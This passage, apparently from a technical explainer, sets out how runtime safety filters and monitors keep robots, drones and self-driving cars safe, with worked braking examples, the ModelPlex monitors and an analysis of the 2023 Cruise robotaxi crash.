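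The braking example illustrates the induction. When the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, 14 metres from the obstacle, the predictive filter accepts a command to hold speed. The vehicle then has 13 metres left and needs 12.5 to stop. If the planner repeats the command, the monitor calculates that only 12 metres would remain, less than the 12.5 needed to stop, so the filter brakes. This leaves the vehicle with 12.02 metres, and it now needs 11.52 to stop. The planner can reduce the margin between the distance left and the stopping distance to zero, but no further.

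A machine rarely has exact information about its state, so Hsu and colleagues express the theorem in terms of its "information state", the information available to it. This can be the set of all states that fit the sensor readings so far, in which case a command passes only if the fallback would work from every one of them. In one of their examples, a robot moves through a building without a map. The filter accepts a movement only if the robot could then brake to a stop inside the area its sensors have already found to be free. New readings can only enlarge this area, so a stopping path from one cycle is still available in the next. The argument holds only if the robot's position is known exactly, its sensors never report occupied space as free, and nothing in the building moves.

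### The premises

Seven premises have to hold before the theorem applies to a real machine:

1. The machine starts safely. It must be in S when the filter takes over, and being outside the failure set is not enough.
2. The model has a valid disturbance bound. For every step the machine really takes, some disturbance within the bound must explain the result.
3. The monitor is sound. It never accepts a command after which the fallback might fail.
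4. The machine has adequate knowledge of its state. The true state must be among those that the filter treats as possible.
5. The fallback works. The brakes, motors or rotors must carry it out as the model predicts, for as long as necessary.
6. The filter completes each check in time for the fallback to take over.
7. No command reaches the controller by a path around the filter.

Worn brakes, a dirty lens or an overloaded processor can each make one of these assumptions false. RoboGuard, a filter for robots that use language models to plan, has a theorem about plans that also holds only under certain assumptions.

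A trivial disturbance bound always exists. Hsu and colleagues mention a model in which the "disturbance" is simply the next state, whatever it turns out to be. No observation could contradict this model, but no fallback is safe under it, because the next state might always be a crash. The designer has to find a bound wide enough to be true and narrow enough to leave the machine some safe actions to choose from.

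The safety proof for the drone software of Desai and colleagues explicitly accounts for timing. Their monitor checks only the drone's state, once per period, and assumes the planner may issue any command in a known range. It hands control to the fallback if some sequence of such commands could take the drone out of the safe set within two periods. One period may pass before the next check, and the second gives the fallback time to act. In their sample program, the planner runs every 10 milliseconds, the fallback every 60 and the monitor every 150, so each check must cover the next 300 milliseconds.

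This caution makes the monitor intervene earlier than a filter that checks each command. Suppose the braking vehicle can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and its monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. In two periods of full acceleration, it would cover 2.04 metres and reach 10.4 metres per second, from which it needs 13.52 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to intervene at about 15.6 metres, even if the planner is already braking. A filter that checks each command can allow the same acceleration until about 14 metres.

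Desai and colleagues also build the seventh premise into their software. The planner and its fallback write to the same output channels, and the monitor enables only one of them at a time. Several guarded modules can run together only if no two write to the same channel. If each module also meets its own premises, all their guarantees hold at once.

### Why the filter may reject a safe command

The monitor must accept a command only if the fallback will work afterwards, but it may reject commands that are safe. A monitor required only to accept every safe command might also accept unsafe ones, and a single false acceptance would break the induction. Designers therefore make the monitor reject any command whose safety is in doubt.

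False rejections most often happen because the monitor tests a particular fallback. A car may be moving too fast to stop before a fallen branch but still be able to steer around it. If its fallback is only to brake, the monitor will reject a command to maintain that speed.

The theorem covers only safety, so even a monitor that rejected everything would satisfy it. Desai and colleagues therefore separately require progress, meaning that from every safe state the fallback must bring the drone within finite time into an inner region where the planner can safely take over again. Their safety proof does not use this requirement, but without it the drone could hover under the fallback's control indefinitely.

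### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee, which control theorists also call a robust one:

x_k ∉ F for every k ≥ 0 and every w₀, w₁, … in W

A probabilistic guarantee replaces the bound with a probability distribution over disturbances and tolerates a small chance of failure δ:

P(x_k ∉ F for every k ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probabilistic and worst-case guarantees are equivalent if δ is zero and the distribution can produce every disturbance in W. If δ is greater than zero, the machine may crash even though every assumption is true. Under a worst-case guarantee, a crash means that at least one assumption was false, so investigators know to look for a false assumption.

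Worst-case guarantees make a machine more cautious. Suppose bad road surfaces can reduce a vehicle's braking limit from 4 to 3.2 metres per second squared. A filter that allows for this without measuring the surface has to reserve 15.6 metres for a stop from 10 metres per second instead of 12.5, even on a dry road. If the limit falls below 3.6 on only one day in a thousand, a probabilistic filter could reserve 13.9 metres. The remaining risk is concentrated on that one day, when every stop that uses the whole reserve may end in a collision.

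Hsu and colleagues warn that a self-driving car may fail systematically under certain rare conditions and still count as statistically safe. They consider probabilistic guarantees suitable where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner should not bump into toddlers, but people may accept it if this happens rarely enough. In traffic, many dangerous events are improbable because they are extreme, so a probabilistic assessment can miss them.

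### Why a per-step figure misleads

Some probabilistic guarantees limit the chance of failure at each step instead of over the whole operation. A filter that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If the steps are independent and each has a failure chance p, the chance of n steps without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of an hour without failure is 0.9999 to the power of 36,000, or about 3 percent. To keep the hourly risk of failure to 1 percent, p must be at most about 3 in 10 million.

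| Chance of failure per step | One hour without failure | 1,000 hours without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.7% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 96.5% | practically 0 |
| 2.8 in 10 million | 99.0% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.996% | 96.5% |

Hobbs and colleagues cite an aviation threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours. At ten independent steps a second, that threshold would allow about 3 failures in 100 trillion steps.

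Real steps are seldom independent, because a wet road or a dirty lens lasts for thousands of cycles. At 1 failure in 10,000 steps, an average hour contains 3.6 failing steps. Those failures could be concentrated in one hour out of every 10,000 or spread across every hour, so with only the per-step rate, the chance of at least one failure in an hour could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100 percent.

A designer who cannot justify assuming that the steps are independent can add up their individual risks instead. The risk over 36,000 steps is never more than this sum, however the steps depend on one another. A per-step limit of 2.8 in 10 million therefore still keeps the hourly risk to about 1 percent. For a per-step limit of 1 in 10,000, the sum is 360 percent, so it gives no useful limit on the hourly risk.

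### What developers can claim for a learned filter

A learned monitor is usually a neural network that estimates how safe a state or command is. Some of the methods that Hsu and colleagues reviewed in 2023 train the network with a signal that only distinguishes failure from non-failure. Such a network learns slowly and only from actual failures, so it needs a good simulator or records of past accidents. Training on the distance to the failure set lets the network also learn from near misses. Neither kind of training guarantees anything about states the network has not encountered.

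Developers can get a statistical guarantee by testing the finished filter on cases not used in its training. If n independent test runs produce no failures, they can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per run, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing no failures. For example, 300 one-hour runs without a failure would support a limit of 1 percent per hour. Meeting the aviation threshold this way would take about three billion failure-free hours.

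The limit applies only if the test cases and later operation come from the same distribution, and it limits the average failure rate over that distribution. A filter that fails less than 1 percent of the time overall might still fail every time at one particular junction. A new planner can also take the machine into situations that were rare in the tests. The developers would then have to repeat the tests, whereas the safety filter theorem holds for any planner.

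A stronger claim is possible if there is a known limit on how quickly a learned function changes between neighbouring states. If the safety condition holds with some margin at a sample point, it also holds within a certain distance of that point, so enough samples can cover a whole region. Hsu and colleagues cite work by Robey and others, who learned barrier functions from expert demonstrations and verified them with conditions based on smoothness.

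Another approach is to train a network to produce the fallback and keep the monitor conventional. The monitor checks every state the machine could reach under that fallback, as in the spacecraft filter of Abate and colleagues. The theorem holds however the designer found the fallback, so a badly trained network makes the filter reject more commands but does not make it unsafe. Hsu and colleagues describe their own example, in which they trained one network to escape and another to produce the most harmful disturbances. Computing the reachable states made their filter somewhat more conservative.

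The guarantee is worst-case only if the monitor covers every disturbance within the bound. Bastani and Li, whose method also appears in that review, instead simulate the learned fallback under a random sample of disturbances, which gives a probabilistic guarantee.

### Checking that the proof still applies

Nobody can list in advance everything that might make a real machine depart from its model, so *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks during operation whether the machine still behaves as the model allows. The method starts from a safety proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In this logic, a formula such as A → [α]P means that if A is true at the start, P is true after every possible run of the system α (Platzer, 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*). The model may leave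 choices open, such as whether a car accelerates or brakes, and the proof then covers every controller that stays within those choices.

Mitsch and Platzer use a water tank as their running example. A controller measures the water level x, sets the net inflow f and acts again after at most ε seconds. The tank overflows above the level m. The model permits any flow with

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

If a tank holds x litres, its limit is m litres, and the next decision comes within ε seconds, an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε litres per second cannot push the tank past its limit before that decision. The same reasoning applies to each later cycle, so by induction the tank never exceeds its limit. For example, if a 10-litre tank holds 8 litres and the next decision comes within 2 seconds, the highest permitted inflow is 1 litre per second.

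ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor from such a model. One kind, the controller monitor, checks each command before it reaches the valves. With 8 litres in the tank, it accepts an inflow of 0.5 litres per second and rejects 1.2.

A model monitor checks whether successive readings fit the model. After 2 seconds at 0.5 litres per second, the tank should hold 9 litres. If the sensor reads 9.3, the tank has not overflowed and the controller has made no mistake, but the model is missing something, such as a leak through the inlet valve. The safety proof no longer applies to the tank, so the fallback takes over.

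A model monitor detects a departure only after it has occurred, which may be too late. A prediction monitor therefore assumes a limit δ on the difference between the actual and commanded flow, and accepts a command only if it is safe throughout that range. For the tank, the highest permitted inflow becomes (m − x)/ε − δ. If δ is 0.2 litres per second, this maximum falls from 1 to 0.8 litres per second. The reading of 9.3 litres corresponds to an excess flow of 0.15 litres per second, so it departs from the exact model but is within the prediction monitor's limit. Mitsch and Platzer stress that some such limit is unavoidable, because no controller could guarantee safety if the real system could depart from the model without bound between two readings.

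A monitor for the exact model would almost always raise an alarm, because no real sensor would read precisely 9 litres. Designers therefore add bounded sensor error, clock drift and flow fluctuations to the model before they prove it safe. The monitor then checks whether any disturbance within those bounds could explain the readings. Frequent alarms are a sign that the model needs revision.

Mitsch and Platzer point out how easily mistakes occur when monitor conditions are written by hand, even ones that look as simple as the tank's. The model resets its clock to zero in every cycle, so a programmer might check that the clock reads zero, but by the next reading it may show any value up to ε. Their software avoids such errors by deriving the monitor within a theorem prover. The prover starts with the claim that the model can lead from the old readings to the new ones, then simplifies it until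 only arithmetic conditions remain. These can't be settled in advance because they depend on the readings. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which uses the method with a safety model for self-driving cars, describes how the monitor finishes the proof at runtime by filling in the measured values.

The prover finishes the safety proof before the machine starts, so a long proof does not slow a fast control loop. The proof for a ground robot that avoids collisions took 3,350 steps, against 38 for the water tank, but at runtime the monitor only evaluates a formula, in time proportional to the formula's length. Because computers round numbers, the software replaces each value with a small interval that is certain to contain it. The condition x ≤ m passes only if the upper end of the interval for x is no higher than the lower end of the interval for m. This rule keeps the check sound, but it may cause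 another false rejection when a level is just below the limit.

Platzer describes such monitors as a "safety sandbox" for reinforcement learning, in which a program can learn by trial and error without anyone having to verify what it has learned. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors do not measure every quantity in the model.

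Even a correct monitor could fail if a compiler translated it wrongly into machine code. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) ruled this out in *VeriPhy* with a chain of proofs from the model to the executable program. They used three theorem provers, one of them to verify another, and evaluated the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware. Their safety argument then depends on the physical environment behaving as the model allows, which the monitors check while the robot runs.

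## What can a formal guarantee not cover?

Even when proofs extend from the model down to the machine code, people still have to decide which outcomes count as failures and supply figures for the brakes, the wind and the speed of the computer. A guarantee doesn't cover a harm that nobody listed, and it may not hold at all if one of the figures is wrong. Most of the gaps that follow would remain even if every sensor were perfect.

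### Harms missing from the specification

A filter checks commands only against its own failure set. If that set contains only collisions with people, the filter will let a kitchen robot put a hot pan on a plastic tray. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, argues that individually safe actions can add up to an unsafe sequence. A specification that applies to one action at a time does not cover this kind of harm.

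A crash in San Francisco shows how much the wording of a specification can matter. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi was crossing a junction while a pedestrian walked against the signal in the crosswalk on the far side. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. During the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian was in the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour. Its learned prediction model had correctly predicted that she would leave the lane before the taxi arrived.

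A specification that only prohibited hitting people would have allowed this acceleration. But California's vehicle code requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect the pedestrian. Koopman thinks the taxi may have broken this rule. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane then struck the woman and threw her into the taxi's path, and the taxi's higher speed left less time to react.

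Engineers can add a missing rule once they have thought of it. But some Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through a crash like this one, and the phrase "insane hypothetical" came up in the company's discussions. Koopman answers that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The consulting firm that analysed the crash reported no hardware or software faults. The standard ISO 21448 covers such cases, where a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. It helps engineers search for missing hazards, but they cannot prove that they have found them all.

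### A wrong model or disturbance bound

Small errors in a filter's model can cause a collision even when its calculation is correct. Suppose the braking vehicle from earlier is travelling at 10 metres per second, and its filter assumes the brakes can slow it at 4 metres per second squared. The filter may let it come within 12.5 metres of an obstacle before braking fully. If worn brakes deliver only 3.6 metres per second squared, 10 percent less than assumed, the vehicle needs 13.9 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at 3.2 metres per second.

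Published experiments can rely on very narrow disturbance bounds. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan flew two 700-gram quadrotors that the planner had directed to the same point, and their filter kept the drones apart. The filter's model allowed for an unexplained horizontal acceleration of at most half a millionth of a metre per second squared, which for a drone of this mass corresponds to a force equal to the weight of about 0.04 milligrams. Air from the other drone's rotors almost certainly pushed harder than that, so the theorem behind the filter probably did not apply, though the flight is good evidence that the filter worked in that room.

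Engineers usually measure how far the real machine departs from the model and widen the bound accordingly. Monitors such as ModelPlex's can also catch some departures while the machine is running.

It is harder to set a bound on what people might do. Hsu and colleagues describe filters that adjust the bound during operation, for example by assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules or by learning from how a nearby person has behaved so far. In a method by Fisac and others, the robot tracks how well its model has been predicting human motion and accounts for this in its plans. These filters are less cautious, but they usually no longer guarantee safety for all time unless the designer makes further assumptions about human behaviour.

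### When no command satisfies the filter

A filter can require a command that the machine cannot carry out. The cruise controller, for example, required braking at 5 metres per second squared from brakes capable of 4. Llanes and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a drone has plenty of power but the barrier condition gives the filter no way to correct the command.

Suppose a drone must stay on one side of a vertical wall, and h is its distance from the wall. The drone's commands are its thrust and its roll rate, and neither changes h or ḣ immediately. A designer might therefore base the condition on the sideways acceleration, which is

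ÿ = (τ/m)·sin φ

where τ is the thrust, m the mass and φ the roll angle. When the drone hovers level, sin φ is zero, so no amount of thrust moves it sideways. A roll command changes φ only over the following moments. At that instant, then, the condition does not depend on any command. As soon as the drone tilts, thrust matters again, so the designer can't solve the problem by choosing one higher derivative for every state.

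Llanes and colleagues avoid this by building the barrier function from a simulated fallback manoeuvre. The fallback pulls the drones towards a separation of one metre sideways and one metre vertically, as if springs connected them. The filter simulates this motion for up to a second and measures how far inside a known safe set the drones end up. A small roll changes the result, so the condition depends on the commands even when the drones hover.

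The filter's optimisation can still fail to find a solution, in which case the filter applies the fallback. This is expected to happen only rarely, when a smooth approximation in the calculation differs a lot from the exact value.

### Violations between time steps

Many filters predict the machine's state only at separate instants. If a drone flies at 8 metres per second and its filter predicts its position every 0.1 seconds, the predicted positions are 0.8 metres apart. A pole 30 centimetres wide could stand between two of them, and the drone would hit it even though both positions are free of collision.

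Hsu and colleagues therefore warn that a proof for separate time steps needs a further argument about the time between them. In this example, the designer can enlarge the pole by 0.4 metres on each side, so that any straight path through the real pole has at least one predicted position inside the enlarged one. For more complicated motion, the filter can compute every position the machine might occupy during the interval. Either method can close the gap completely, but both make the filter reject some safe paths.

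The two-drone filter checks nine instants within the next second for one at which the drones are certain to be inside the known safe set. The published pseudocode has no separate test for a collision before then. If the fallback had to move one drone past the other to reach the right separation, the drones could in principle pass the check and still collide.

### Missed computing deadlines

A correct decision can also arrive too late. If the braking vehicle is exactly 12.5 metres from the obstacle and the order to brake comes one cycle late, the vehicle covers another metre at full speed. It then has 11.5 metres left and hits the obstacle at 2.8 metres per second.

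In the experiment with two quadrotors, each drone carried a Jetson TX2, a small single-board computer, and the filter's model had eight state variables. A check most often took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds, including about half a millisecond for the optimisation. Llanes and colleagues ran the control loop at 100 hertz, which leaves 10 milliseconds per cycle, and report that up to 250 hertz was possible. They saved time by concentrating the nine instants around the one that had mattered most in the previous cycle.

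A proof requires an upper limit on how long a check can take. The most common computing time doesn't provide that limit, and ordinary operating systems rarely do either. Larger models also take much longer, because the filter evaluates its barrier function at every corner of a box of possible states, and a box with n variables has 2ⁿ corners. Eight variables give 256 corners, and sixteen give 65,536. Llanes and colleagues suggest that each additional drone could run its own copy of the algorithm, as long as the model in each copy stays small.

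If a check overruns, the machine can continue with the escape that the filter approved in an earlier cycle, provided that the approval allowed for the delay. The drone software of Desai and colleagues allows for it by looking two monitoring periods ahead. The time taken to compute commands must also be allowed for. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that the robot and its surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation, so a well-chosen target may be out of date before the robot acts on it. A filter should therefore check a command against the state in which it will take effect, which may differ from the state at the last sensor reading.

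### From an approved path to the actual motion

A filter that approves a planned path still has to allow for the controller's errors in following it. In tests by Desai and colleagues, a drone overshot its waypoints and hit obstacles that its planned path avoided. One remedy is to calculate the largest possible distance between the plan and the machine, and to keep every planned path at least that far from obstacles. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) computes this distance before the flight.

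The calculation treats the problem as a pursuit, in which the drone follows a target point that the planner moves through space. It assumes the worst case, in which the target moves away from the drone as fast as the planner could ever move it and the wind always blows in the direction that hinders the drone most. If the drone can stay within a certain distance of the target under these conditions, it can stay within that distance on every path a planner might produce.

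Let r be the drone's state relative to the target, including its position, speed and tilt. The computer calculates

V(r) = max over target motions and winds of min over drone commands of the greatest distance ever reached from r

If the drone is powerful enough to keep up with the target, V settles at a finite value as the time horizon grows. The smallest value of V is the tracking margin. This margin depends on how the drone and the target move relative to each other but not on where the obstacles are, so the same margin works on any map.

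During the flight, the software repeats four steps:

1. It detects nearby obstacles and enlarges each one by the tracking margin.
2. The planner finds a path around the enlarged obstacles, using its simple model.
3. If the drone is about to exceed the margin, the controller takes its command from a table computed in advance. Otherwise it may use any control method.
4. The drone carries out the command, and the cycle begins again.

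Herbert and colleagues tried this in simulation on a quadrotor with ten state variables. The target could move at up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction, and the wind could add up to 0.1. Ten variables are too many for a direct calculation, so the team split the problem into three smaller ones, one for each direction. The resulting margin was 0.81 metres in each direction. The simulated drone stayed within it on a 24-metre flight among obstacles that it could detect only from 2 metres away. Each cycle took about 25 milliseconds on a desktop computer, within the 100 milliseconds available.

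A margin of 0.81 metres is large for such a slow target. Two obstacles must be more than 1.62 metres apart, plus the drone's own width, for the planner to find a path between them. The assumptions are also strict: all obstacles must stand still, and the assumed wind of 0.1 metres per second counts as calm on the Beaufort scale. Herbert and colleagues leave the effects of discrete time steps to other methods. FaSTrack therefore accounts for the difference between the planned path and the actual motion only if its assumptions about disturbances and timing hold.

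### When the fallback is unsafe

Stopping works as a fallback for a warehouse cart but not for a fixed-wing aircraft. It can also fail for a humanoid robot in mid-stride, because the robot's weight may be well in front of its standing foot, and it would fall over if its joints locked. Its fallback has to take another step or two until the robot stands still on both feet. Designers can also train such a fallback. Hsu and colleagues show a four-legged robot whose learned safety policy keeps it upright when a person kicks it.

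A car that stops in a live traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance, so developers of self-driving cars often want the car to leave the lane first. The industry calls the intended result a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term describes only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

Cruise's cars had several fallbacks of this kind. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator lists five degraded states. After a moderate malfunction, the car was supposed to pull over. After a more serious one, it would gradually slow and steer out of high-risk areas such as junctions. If it lost its main driving functions entirely, it would stop quickly in its lane. A separate system handled collisions and chose a response based partly on what the car had hit and where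 on the car the impact had occurred.

In the crash of October 2023, the taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. The collision system wrongly identified a side impact. Koopman gives the sequence that followed, in seconds after the taxi first touched her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
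| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the motion |
| within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the taxi, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the taxi into a degraded state, and it begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her feet and lower legs were in view of one of its cameras the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs after the collision but did not classify or track them. The wheel slip ended the manoeuvre early; without it, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. A check on whether the car was moving as expected therefore limited the harm, although the software never identified a person underneath the car.

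The crash shows that a fallback also depends on assumptions. Pulling over is a sensible response to many malfunctions and minor collisions, but only if nobody is under the car. A proof that the car can reach the kerb without hitting any tracked object would not have protected this pedestrian, because the car was no longer tracking her. The crash is not a counterexample to any theorem, since the published documents do not describe a formally verified filter and parts of the technical analysis are blacked out.

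Koopman recommends that after a collision a car stay still until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff could have seen what had happened, but the taxi started moving again one-twentieth of a second after it stopped. The city had criticised Cruise when its stranded cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that the resulting pressure to leave quickly may have influenced the design.

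### Safety without progress

A filter can meet its safety guarantee while the robot never reaches its goal. Suppose a barrier filter limits a robot's speed towards a round pillar to α·h, where h is the remaining distance. The goal is directly behind the pillar, and the planner keeps commanding the robot to drive straight ahead. The filter chooses the acceptable command closest to the planner's, which is to drive straight ahead more slowly. The robot therefore keeps slowing as it approaches the pillar and never goes around it, which engineers call a deadlock. A slight push to the side would free the robot from a round pillar, but in a U-shaped recess it would remain stuck until the planner chose another route.

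The problem gets worse around other people if the filter assumes that they will always do the most dangerous thing possible. Suppose a car is joining a stream of traffic that moves at 15 metres per second. It needs 5 seconds to reach that speed and covers 37.5 metres in that time. A driver behind who keeps a constant speed covers 75 metres, so a gap of a little over 37.5 metres would be enough. If the filter must assume that the driver could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the driver could cover 100 metres, and the gap must be more than 62.5 metres. In steady traffic with gaps of 50 metres, the car would never leave the junction. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

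A bound based on traffic rules or on likely behaviour may let the car go, but it relies on other drivers to behave as expected. A planner that takes the filter into account, like the one Akametalu and others trained, can also help, for example by steering gently around another car before the filter has any reason to intervene. Such a planner leaves the guarantee intact because the filter still checks every command, but it does not ensure that the machine will reach its goal.

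Some goals are impossible to reach safely. In the flight with two drones, the planner sent both to the same point, and the filter kept them a safe distance apart around it. Neither drone could have reached that point without making the other give way.

### Conflicts between correct filters

Two filters can each be correct and still fail together, because each may rely on a fallback that the other forbids. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 11 metres from an obstacle and can't stop in time, but can steer into the lane on its left. A filter that prevents collisions with the obstacle can correctly classify this state as safe. A second filter prevents collisions with cars in the left lane, and its fallback is to stay in the current lane. If there is a car on the left, no command avoids both collisions, but the second filter also classifies the state as safe because the obstacle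 is not in its failure set.

The overlap of two safe sets is not necessarily a safe set. Every state in the overlap has a way to avoid the first failure and a way to avoid the second, but these may be different. Running the filters one after the other doesn't help, since the later filter can undo the earlier one's correction. A single optimisation problem that includes both conditions may have no solution.

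Filters at different levels can conflict in the same way. FaSTrack's 0.81-metre margin is based on a drone that can tilt by up to 10 degrees. Another team might add a filter that limits the tilt to 5 degrees so that the drone won't spill its cargo. The new filter would meet its specification, but the drone might then be too slow to follow the planner's target, and the margin would no longer hold. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that safety in one layer of a robot does not ensure the safety of the whole.

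The most reliable solution is to combine all the failure sets into one and compute a safe set with a fallback that avoids them all. For the car, this means modeling the vehicles in both lanes together, which adds state variables and can quickly make the calculation impractical. Otherwise, each filter's designers have to state what they need from the rest of the system. For the drone, they would state that the tracking margin is valid only if no other component limits the tilt to less than 10 degrees, and engineers would have to recalculate the margin whenever that condition changed.

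### More proof or a better specification

Further proofs can close several of these gaps. Engineers can prove that a machine is safe between time steps, that its controller stays close to the planned path, that the optimisation always has a fallback, and that several filters are compatible. They can also prove that each check finishes on time if they use hardware and software with a known worst-case running time. These guarantees usually make the machine slower or more cautious.

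No proof can establish that the brakes will decelerate the machine at 4 metres per second squared or that the wind will stay below a certain speed. Those assumptions need measurement, inspection and monitoring for as long as the machine is in service.

Addressing harms missing from the specification and unsuitable fallbacks requires a better specification. After the Cruise crash, it is easy to write a rule that a car that may have hit a person must stay still until someone has located that person. A filter could enforce this by keeping the brakes on. But people still have to decide how long the car may wait for an answer, and what it should do if it is blocking a fire engine.

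## How do live sensor data change the decision to accept or reject?

Even when the specification stays the same, the commands that satisfy it can change from one sensor reading to the next. Sensor data affect a filter's check in four ways:

1. They give the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. They show where obstacles are and which space is free.
3. They provide estimates of physical parameters, such as tyre grip, that determine how well the fallback will work.
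4. They determine the size of the uncertainty margin, because a filter has to reserve more room when its position estimate is poor or its data are old.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, writes the check as a function φ(x, o) of the machine's state x and an observation o, such as a map of a robot's surroundings. A state counts as safe if φ is at least zero, so each new observation can change which states are safe. Sensors deliver observations only at intervals, and the filter must use the latest one until the next arrives.

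### The same request under different readings

The vehicle from the earlier braking examples is travelling at 10 metres per second with 20 metres free ahead of it. Its planner requests that speed for the next 0.1 seconds. The vehicle would travel 1 metre in that time, so the filter accepts the request only if the vehicle could then stop within the remaining 19 metres. The table shows what happens when the inputs change, with braking limits in metres per second squared.

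| Sensor input | Metres left after holding speed | Metres needed to stop | Holding speed | Full braking now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, braking limit 4 | 19 | 12.5 | accepted | works |
| Dry road, but the speed is 12.5 metres per second | 18.75 | 19.5 | rejected | works |
| Braking limit 3 | 19 | 16.7 | accepted | works |
| Braking limit 3, with a 3-metre allowance | 19 | 19.7 | rejected | works |
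| Braking limit 2 | 19 | 25 | rejected | fails |
| Dry road, only 13 metres confirmed free | 12 | 12.5 | rejected | works |

With a braking limit of 3 m/s², the request passes with 2.3 metres to spare before any allowance for sensor error and delay. A 3-metre allowance, which might be 2 metres for error in the position estimate and 1 metre for data that are 0.1 seconds old, makes the filter reject the same request on the same road with the same vehicle. Better sensors would make the filter accept it again if they reduced the allowance to 2.3 metres or less.

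With a braking limit of 2 metres per second squared, no command is safe. Even if the vehicle braked fully at once, it would hit the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second, so the filter can only reduce the force of the impact. The vehicle could have stopped within 20 metres on this surface only if it had been travelling at 8.9 metres per second or less when the reading arrived.

Rejecting the request prevents a collision only when the braking limit is between 2.5 and 2.63. Above that range the filter accepts the request, and below it even full braking fails. The range is narrow because the vehicle covers only a metre in one cycle at constant speed, whereas a change in grip can alter the stopping distance by many metres.

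In the last row, the filter rejects the request because no sensor has confirmed that the road beyond 13 metres is empty, though it may well be. The vehicle can still brake to a stop in the 12.5 metres it needs.

The same figures show how long an approval stays valid. On the dry road, the vehicle could hold its speed for 0.75 seconds before it had to brake, but with a braking limit of 3 it could do so for only 0.33 seconds. In *SEO*, Odema, Ferlez and colleagues (2023) calculate such an expiry time for a simulated self-driving car and use it to save energy. The sensor software that feeds the filter always runs at full rate, while the rest can run less often when the expiry time is long. Close to an obstacle, the expiry time is short and all the software runs at nearly full rate. The paper reports energy efficiency gains of up to 89.9 percent. The filter's guarantee does not depend on the slowed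 software, although the car may drive less smoothly if that software misses something.

### Moving through unmapped space

A robot that can always stop within observed free space stays safe as its map grows, as in the earlier example of a building without a map. The same argument applies to fallbacks other than braking. In *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019), Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues treat everything the sensors have not yet seen as an obstacle and compute the safe set from a value function. When the observed free space grows, every earlier escape remains available, so every state that was safe before is still safe.

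The robot can update its safe set late without risking a collision, because an old safe set is smaller than necessary and only causes extra interventions. This is useful because the value function takes a long time to compute. Bajcsy and colleagues shorten the calculation by updating the function only where new readings have changed the map.

Suppose the vehicle has 13 metres confirmed free and brakes for one cycle. It now has 12.02 metres left and needs 11.52 to stop. If the next sensor reading confirms another 5 metres, the vehicle has 17.02 metres and can hold its speed again. If the reading confirms no more free space, the vehicle continues to brake and stops within the distance already confirmed free.

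Bajcsy and colleagues' main example is a simulated car with a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second. Because it cannot stop, it must always be able to keep turning within the known space. At the start, the only space known to be free of obstacles is within 1.5 metres of the car. The researchers gave the car either a laser scanner with a range of 3 metres in all directions or a camera with a 60-degree view and a range of 20 metres, and they paired each sensor with two planners. They also used the method on a small wheeled robot whose learned planner worked from camera images alone.

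The guarantee still depends on a static scene and error-free sensing, and it also limits speed. On a dry road, the braking vehicle can travel at up to 12.6 metres per second if its sensors confirm 20 metres of clear road, and at up to 17.9 if they confirm 40. Doubling the sensor range raises the maximum speed by only 41 percent.

Many planners lose more speed than this because they plan only inside known free space and have to end each plan with a stop there. *FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by computing two trajectories for a drone in every planning step. The first leads towards the goal and may cross unknown space. The second branches off while the drone is still in known free space and ends with a stop there. The drone follows the first trajectory only as far as the branching point. If the planner has found no new solution by then, the drone takes the second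 and stops. In cluttered spaces it had not mapped beforehand, the drone flew at up to 7.8 metres per second, about twice as fast as with the team's earlier methods.

### Observations that shrink the safe set

The argument about growing maps fails when something moves, because space that was free a second ago may now contain a person. Derajić points out that a new observation can then shrink the safe set, so a machine that passed the filter's check under the old observation may be outside the new set.

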